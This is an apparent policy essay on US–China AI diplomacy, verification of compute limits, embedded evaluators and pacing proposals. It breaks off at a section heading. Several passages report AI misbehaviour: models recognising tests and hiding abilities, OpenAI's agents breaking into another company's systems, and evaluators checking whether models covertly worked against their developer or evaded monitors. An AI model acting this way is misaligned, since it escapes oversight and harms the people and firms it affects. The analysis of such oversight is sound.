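Even a balanced deal fails if each side expects the other to break it secretly. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A new missile needs a factory and a launcher, but a better way of training a model may be an idea that a few researchers share. Inspectors could count chips and data centres instead, but in the long run better methods may let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting only the largest data centres would then miss some of the danger.

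Slow detection of violations is especially harmful to a country with a short lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to stop, but China secretly carries on at full speed. If the Americans notice after two months, they resume with a four-month lead, but if they notice after eight, they resume two months behind. A country with a five-year lead could wait much longer for evidence before falling behind.

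Competition between companies adds to this fear because it rewards secrecy. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves, and depend on what developers report or agree to show them. A government could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and not notice one of its own companies breaking it. This is a particular worry in China, where any of dozens of capable developers might hope to get ahead while the others waited.

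States can secretly break agreements even without commercial competition. After signing the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in the world, using state laboratories that didn't compete for customers. The convention had no inspection system. Technical checks might make an AI agreement safer than that one, but only if governments allow them.

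### Foreigners in the laboratory

Chatham House thinks neither China nor the United States will accept an enforceable agreement at present. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through an international agreement, because it can regulate the industry at home whenever it likes.

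Both claims need qualifying. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so inspecting those would reveal little that a download doesn't. The more sensitive secrets are unreleased models, training methods and the chips a developer uses, including any it obtained despite American controls. American law can't restrain Moonshot, so an American government that feared Chinese models would have a strong reason to want an international agreement. Chatham House's argument applies to an administration that worries more about losing its lead than about what Chinese developers might release.

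Companies have their own reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. American developers already accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training on the answers of American models, and an inspector from a rival's country could take home information more valuable than those answers. OpenAI's pilot with four outside groups shows that a frontier company can tolerate giving outsiders considerable access, so the obstacle is whom the inspectors might work for.

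Even without commercial secrets to protect, governments would still want to hide military and intelligence work, and it is difficult to inspect only part of a laboratory that serves both commercial and government customers. The Cold War suggests that resistance to inspection can weaken. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, Soviet inspectors also watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. They could check what left the plant without learning everything that happened inside.

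### Competition over who makes the rules

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in global AI rules and has also founded an organisation of its own. The Trump administration rejects global rules altogether. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with security risks together.

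The choice of forum affects the outcome. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where China can seek support among developing countries. The United States has more influence in small groups of its partners. Chatham House describes one of these, Pax Silica, as a coalition based on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage rather than common values. Qing complains of exclusive "small circles" that bypass the UN and ignore the demands of poorer countries.

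None of the global bodies that now exist can order a developer to do anything.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Publish a yearly report on the evidence | Prescribe policies or inspect developers |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discuss priorities and publish the chairs' summary | Adopt binding rules |
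| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | Help align strategies, rules and technical standards | Bind states that stay out |

The General Assembly set up the two UN bodies in August 2025 and limited them to civilian uses of AI. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still be useful. Chatham House argues that states can't negotiate without some shared assessment of the risks. A report by experts from many countries is harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda than one from either government. Such a report would not help much with risks that only AI developers have the data to measure.

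The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Delegates agreed on the importance of flexible rules, narrower digital divides, technical cooperation and human rights, according to *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (Zhang, 2026), a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. Almost any government could accept that list. Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus reduces agreements to what the least willing member will accept, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI.

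The World AI Cooperation Organization began work in Shanghai in 2026, a year after China proposed it. Qing presents it as an answer to calls from the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its location and sponsor will make Washington suspicious of any standard it produces. The organization might spread common rules among the countries that use Chinese models, but a limit on frontier development would need the United States to take part, and it is very unlikely to join under Trump.

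Companies have an interest in the choice of forum too. Google wants checks by its proposed American body to be recognised abroad. Chinese developers have a growing foreign market to protect. Zhang reports that their models' weekly traffic on OpenRouter has exceeded that of American models since February. A standard written in Shanghai or Washington could favour products already designed to meet it. The two governments would disagree about principles even if no products were at stake. Qing contrasts a Western emphasis on individual rights with the weight that developing countries place on the public interest and on a fair chance to develop.

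### What other countries want

Most other countries depend on the two powers for AI, and they mainly want access to it. Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South care more about obtaining data centres, training data and computing power than about writing their own rules. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing, a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. The dependent countries fear having to comply with rules written without them.

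Richer countries outside the two powers, often called middle powers, have similar worries. Chatham House thinks their fear of losing access to frontier technology has made them less keen on strict rules. It describes the EU as shifting its priority from safety to competitiveness, and says Britain's government promised AI regulation but concentrated on attracting American investment.

The two powers can use other countries' need for chips to divide them. A country that needs chips from one power may keep quiet about that power's safety record, even if a global limit on frontier models would do it little harm. An agreement that guaranteed access to useful AI in return for support on safety might win these countries over. In its diplomacy, China already offers help with computing power and training alongside its calls for common rules. It is unclear whether its partners would then press Chinese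 developers to be more careful.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed in writing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails but signed nothing. Their September summit produced the only written commitments on AI, which are the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

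The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement. They match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI", and promises the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither version limits what a company may build or requires either government to disclose anything. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also leave unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

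Chinese commentators hoped for more from the dialogue. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI") called for it to cover limits on AI use, keeping systems controllable, preventing misuse, and responding to sudden dangers. Trump lowered expectations almost at once, telling reporters on 26 September that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. By 2 October he had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

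The Shenzhen meeting in November sounded more promising, but the main evidence of any agreement on AI is what American officials said afterwards. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

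| Subject | In writing | In officials' spoken accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Yes, from both governments in September | Trump said he and Xi spent little time on AI |
| Channel for incidents | Yes, from both governments in September | No agreed list of incidents |
| "Joint guardrails" | No agreed text | Trump, in November |
| Humans in military decisions | No text from the November talks | Bessent, in November |

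The military understanding could matter a great deal if it held. It goes further than the November 2024 written statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a hundred in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

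All four obstacles affected these talks. Trump cited America's lead as a reason not to cooperate and rejected global rules in front of a Chinese audience. The September texts avoid the problems of cheating and inspection because they promise only conversation, and neither side can secretly break that promise in any way that matters. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together". A more hopeful reading is that talks often begin this way and officials who already meet regularly can negotiate faster if their leaders change their minds.

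### Two diagnoses, from Beijing and London

Qiushi and Chatham House both describe international rules as slow, fragmented and weakly enforced, and both say that rivalry between major powers has damaged cooperation. Qing gives the example of countries' different rules for reporting software flaws. In 2026, a flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries while governments were slow to share what they knew.

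Qing and Chatham House disagree about who is to blame. Qing blames "individual countries," meaning mainly the United States, for treating AI as a security matter and imposing export controls. The essay does not discuss China's own controls, which were proposed a month before it was published. Chatham House blames both the United States and China, and gives far more attention to companies. It compares the €1 billion that the EU set aside to enforce its AI Act with an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. Companies that earn more by being fast and secretive use their resources to resist costly rules, and governments lack the experts and computing power to check the companies' claims.

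Qing's explanation hardly mentions commercial rivalry. The omission may be political, since China also has companies that compete with one another. But it also shows that distrust between governments and disagreement about principles can explain most of the deadlock without any reference to companies. Chatham House's evidence on lobbying and secrecy suggests that such an explanation would miss something important, particularly in the United States, where private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI.

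Their remedies differ even more. Qing recommends starting with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public-health monitoring and disaster relief, and using successful projects to build trust. Qing also says governments should respect one another's right to choose their own regulations while agreeing on red lines. Starting small is a sensible way to build trust, but it fits badly with the essay's own warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Cooperation on flood forecasts might take years to lead to a limit on AI research, and it would give neither side practice at inspecting a laboratory.

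Chatham House is more pessimistic, arguing that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. Events since its March report give this some support. A White House accord, the US–China channel and calls for a slowdown all followed the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September. The incidents were minor compared with the crisis Chatham House has in mind, and the response consisted of voluntary promises and an agreement to talk.

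A larger crisis might not bring the powers together either. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and, within a year, a partial ban on nuclear tests. The COVID-19 pandemic harmed every country, yet it worsened relations between the United States and China, and governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join. The response to a crisis probably depends largely on whether each side can blame the other. If attackers used a Chinese open-weight model to help them attack an American power grid, Congress might well choose sanctions over a treaty. A near miss in which each country temporarily lost control of its own AI system would be better for diplomacy, but no one can ensure that a crisis will take that form or that people will recover from it.

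### The argument that democracies must win first

Some people think the United States should secure its lead before negotiating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024, and Rendall and colleagues examine it closely. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He argued that a healthy lead would let America give up some of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei shares some of this view. He wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

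The fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, and Rendall and colleagues share it, but they doubt the plan to prevent one by having the United States win the race to superintelligence. The United States might lose. If it seemed to be winning, China might start a war rather than accept permanent inferiority. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for such a war. The plan also requires the US government to use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. And the winner's political system won't matter if it loses control of what it builds.

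The United States' lead may also be too short. Even if it grew to nine months and the United States was willing to let it shrink to three, only about six months would be available for extra safety work. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

The case for racing is strongest when victory looks certain. Suppose America values its own safe victory at 100 and a Chinese victory or a catastrophe at 0. It has a 70 percent chance of winning the race, and a win by either side carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56. An agreement that holds gives America a shared future it values at 80, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76. If China cheats and wins, America gets 0. The agreement is therefore the better choice if its chance of holding is above 56/76,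 or about 74 percent.

If victory were certain, racing would be worth 80, and America would refuse even an agreement that could not fail. This is close to how Trump talks about the lead. But if the danger of the race rose from 20 to 30 percent, racing would be worth only 70, and a reliable agreement would again be the better choice. People who disagree about racing therefore largely disagree about how safe victory would be, how likely it is, and how far anyone can trust an agreement. Fear of a Chinese victory isn't enough to justify racing, because America might also lose the race.

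Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing. They see little in its public behaviour to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence, and note the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. China's October draft and the American rule of November weaken that evidence somewhat, but China's leading developers still publish their models' weights, which is unlike how the Soviet Union handled the bomb. If China isn't racing yet, an open American attempt to win could persuade it to start.

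Lifland's group proposes instead that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

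This plan takes the danger of a race more seriously than Aschenbrenner's does, and a pause that gave up some of the American lead would be more convincing than another statement about guardrails. Its weak point is timing. Qing notes that countries often take years to negotiate a single technical standard, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took about six. If China kept developing during the talks, a nine-month lead could disappear before anyone signed. The United States would have to decide within a few months whether Beijing was negotiating sincerely or stalling. It would also have to know how fast Chinese developers were moving in order to resume as slowly as possible without losing.

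## Monitoring across companies and borders

A government that wants to develop AI no faster than its rival has to find out how fast the rival is developing it. Monitoring means continually collecting information about what developers are doing, and verification means using that information to establish whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, photographing a new data centre from space is monitoring, while using the photographs to determine whether its owner has broken a treaty is verification. Verification is harder because it needs a limit that an outsider can measure. The limit could apply to a developer's chips, the size of its training runs, the share of its computing power that goes into research, or what its models can do.

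### How much detection is enough

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a party gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings an average of

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20 percent.

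A check that detects one violation in ten would be too weak by itself. Two independent checks of this kind would both miss a violation 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so together they would detect 19 percent, which is still slightly too few. Three would detect 27 percent, enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile. But the checks have to fail for different reasons. A satellite and a whistleblower probably do, whereas one false entry in a company's records can mislead every auditor who relies on them.

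More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three checks has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly accusing an honest party, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. An agreement therefore needs some way to settle suspicions, such as a site visit.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also rises with the stakes. If a state valued a secret lead in superintelligence at 1,000 and would lose only 40 if caught, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of detection was above 96 percent. The loss, L, depends on whether the other parties are willing to punish a violator.

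Monitors must detect cheating before the cheater's lead is decisive, meaning so large that the others can no longer catch up or punish the cheater. If gaining that lead takes six months and monitors have a 5 percent chance of noticing the cheating in any one month, they have a 26 percent chance of noticing it within the six months, which is above the 20 percent threshold. But if the other parties need three months to confirm a suspicion and respond, the monitors have to notice in the first three months, and their chance of doing so is only 14 percent. That is below the threshold, so cheating is worthwhile again even though the monitors are as likely to notice it in any one month as before.

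### What each method can observe

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns AI chips and where they are | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing | The computing power of companies and armies | Proposed |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether chips are training models or running them | Undeclared sites | Customers' work, training methods, military projects | Proposed |
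| Remote sensing | Large buildings, power supply, heat | Small sites, and what the chips compute | Little that satellites can't already see | In use |
| Reports of training runs | The size of declared runs | Undeclared runs | Scale and timing of the next model | Compulsory in the EU |
| Outside audit | Whether records and procedures match promises | Anything the company didn't record | Internal procedures, some test results | In use, mostly voluntary |
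| Embedded evaluators | Models and decisions during development | Work outside the agreed access | Unreleased models, training methods | In use at Anthropic, pilot at OpenAI |
| Protected whistleblowing | Concealment that staff know about | What staff don't know or dare not say | Whatever the employee passes on | Some legal protection in California and the EU |

Chips are a natural starting point for monitoring because a frontier model needs thousands of them and most come from Taiwan. A registry could track each new chip from the factory, but it would miss those already sold. Mowshowitz lists a chip security bill among those Amodei supports, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help against smuggling, but a foreign government would learn nothing from it about chips that never left the United States.

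Remote sensing works best on the largest sites. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of big data centres, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Neither can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector in the building might be able to tell, but states are reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

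Reporting takes little effort, but it relies on developers being honest. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reports are more useful when inspectors can compare them with other evidence. For example, inspectors could question a developer that declares only small training runs but owns a data centre with power for 100,000 chips.

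Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate secrecy. If 50 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Neither protection would help an engineer in a Chinese or American military laboratory who spoke to a foreign inspector, since both countries would probably treat that as espionage. A treaty would have to make such reports legal, and potential whistleblowers would have to believe that it had.

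### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because the model may already have done harm inside the company, the risk depends partly on the company's own controls, and a model may notice that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected. In the summer's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to Apollo Research, tests of the finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

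In October 2026, Anthropic began giving evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

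Competition limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, which is much better than redacting without disclosure. Readers still have to trust METR on the main points, and a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American non-profit whose evidence an American company had redacted.

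OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for covertly working against OpenAI's intentions.
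2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects employees' offhand remarks, but it makes it harder to publish what an evaluator might learn only by talking to people.

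Checking specific claims is sensible because "No model has tried to evade our monitors" is far easier to disprove than "we take safety seriously". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, but warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions. Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Another of OpenAI's four, Goodfire, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

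Evaluators at both companies have so far mostly assessed the risks of models and methods. If companies agreed to limit their research, the same evaluators could check compliance, but they would also need records of how each company uses its chips.

### A treaty that uses nearly all of these methods

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that combines most of these methods. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and think superintelligence could well cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

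| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed methods |
| Training run below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

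These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the threshold for the proposed ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect almost no individuals but would cover most serious AI companies and many universities.

The limits on chips and training runs support each other. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴, so a single hidden cluster is too slow for a banned run. But 50 such clusters, costing only about $25 million in total, could finish together in a month if splitting up the work took no extra time. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find them.

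Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity data and whistleblower accounts to find chips. Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might distinguish training from ordinary use and reduce the need for inspections.

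An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The council generally decides by consensus. If that rule applied to inspections, either country could block a visit to its own laboratories, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies. Under the draft, both countries are expected to keep using those agencies anyway. A technical body would run the system day to day, and in an emergency its director could tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council.

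Countries would respond to a breach first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the forbidden work. States outside the treaty would get no AI chips or equipment for making them. These threats raise L in the deterrence formula, so weaker monitoring would be enough. But sabotaging a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a war, so the threat might not be believable. If it were believable, a false alarm could be disastrous.

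The most controversial part of the draft is probably its restriction of research. Scher and colleagues defend it by estimating that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁴, and a limit on training runs would no longer stop it. If AI doubled the pace of this research, the same reduction would take about two years. The draft would therefore ban a narrow set of research and check compliance by interviewing the researchers with the necessary skills, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

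A government with lists of chips and researchers could abuse those lists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is distant or impossible, the world would have accepted surveillance that prevented little harm.

Others may think the draft too lenient because it lets existing chips survive. A country that openly left the treaty could restart training quickly, whereas rebuilding chips and factories from nothing might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI. They also admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, might leak secrets to inspectors and had no political support when they wrote it. They suggest starting with modest steps towards transparency and adding the rest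 as governments become more worried.

### Whether computing power is still worth counting

Internal measurements that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 made limits on the size of a training run look less reliable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more from the same number of operations.

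A law that covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss most of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

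The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough to cover a model trained with anything close to 10²⁶. But the disclosure suggests that a secret project could be smaller than the treaty's designers assumed. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 25,000 H100s three months at half their peak speed. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ would need only 5,000 for the same time, and these would be much easier to hide.

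In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more. Nesov guesses that even with this year's better methods, a model as strong as Fable 5 would still need about 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, counting compute would remain useful against the most dangerous models for a while, but the threshold would have to keep falling.

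Computing operations also differ in how much they improve a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* separates pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from later stages such as training it to reason. The later stages can add much more ability per operation. A regulator who knows only the total number of operations cannot tell how many went into those stages.

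A better target may be all the computing power that a company devotes to research, including its experiments. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers work faster also has reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

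(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to limit research compute. A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the purpose and the model involved. Auditors would check the log, and the public would see what share of its compute went into making models more capable. In the paper's example, pacing cuts this share from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. In Tadepalli's model, that cut would slow software progress by about 42 percent if labour stayed the same. The real effect could be larger, because AI agents that do research also need chips.

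Companies would have a strong reason to label research as something else. Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a developer with a limit of 20 percent might be using 26 percent, which would still be a large reduction from 66 percent.

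In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how much of its research AI performs. By the last measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders would have to check the ratings before using it to enforce any rules.

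### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights defeats many of these methods. Even if inspectors watched all of its training, copies can then run on unregistered machines. The draft treaty would leave clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory unmonitored, which is enough to hold DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 700. Removing a published model's safeguards also takes far fewer computing operations than any of the draft's limits.

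The draft allows people to run existing models, so this is a problem only if some of those models are dangerous. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control the use of chips as well as training, which would be much more intrusive. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a closed model that alarms its developer today could have a downloadable equivalent within a year.

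Chip monitoring would still help somewhat, because although a criminal can run one copy of a model on a small cluster, running thousands of agents at once takes far more hardware. It would help less against biological weapons, since one copy might give an attacker all the advice they need. The last good opportunity to check an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it, and the United States and China have no common test for that stage.

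### Limits on what a model can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model.

An advantage of measuring loss rather than counting operations is that loss also falls when algorithms improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit that would have lasted seven years at the old rate would last one year at the new rate. According to Radar Digital, tests of what the models can do show no equivalent acceleration,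 and researchers do not yet agree on why.

Kaplan finds the proposal valuable but sees three problems with using loss alone. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from a Chinese news site, gives the details:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
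- A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. This would cost almost nothing.
- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reach a similar verdict. As a comic example of cheating, they describe a developer that trains an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They would welcome a limit on loss as one part of a larger scheme, but think other ways of pacing would work better. Losses are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with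 a rival, so a neutral body would probably have to keep a secret test for all companies.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, with independent evaluators inside the companies taking part. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a developer may discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists, as OpenAI did with Astra, whereas it can calculate the size of a training run before the run starts. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do. An agreement could use a low compute threshold to decide which models need examination, and test results to decide what happens to them.

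Both companies published such measurements even though doing so helps competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan released Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's and described this as responding in kind. This reciprocity is encouraging, though a company gives up much less by publishing a graph of past results than by accepting a limit on future ones.

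A temporary halt may be the easiest limit to check. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use their computing power to run models for outside customers. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that the chips were serving customers, without judging which research was dangerous. The customers would have to be outside the company because it could otherwise use the same chips to run thousands of its own AI researchers.

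## Early warning between competitors and between states

Early warning means passing on signs of danger quickly enough for others to act. For example, an evaluator at one company may discover a danger that rival companies or foreign governments need to know about. Someone has to notice the sign, judge it serious, report it and get the report to the right people, who then have to act on it. If each of these five steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about a third of the time.

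The company that gives a warning suffers most of the resulting harm, through embarrassment, lawsuits and lost secrets, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose that admitting an incident would do a company 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding it would do 30. A company that considers only itself will keep quiet unless it thinks the chance of being caught is above one third, even if the warning would spare other people 1,000 units of harm.

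### OpenAI's agents on government websites

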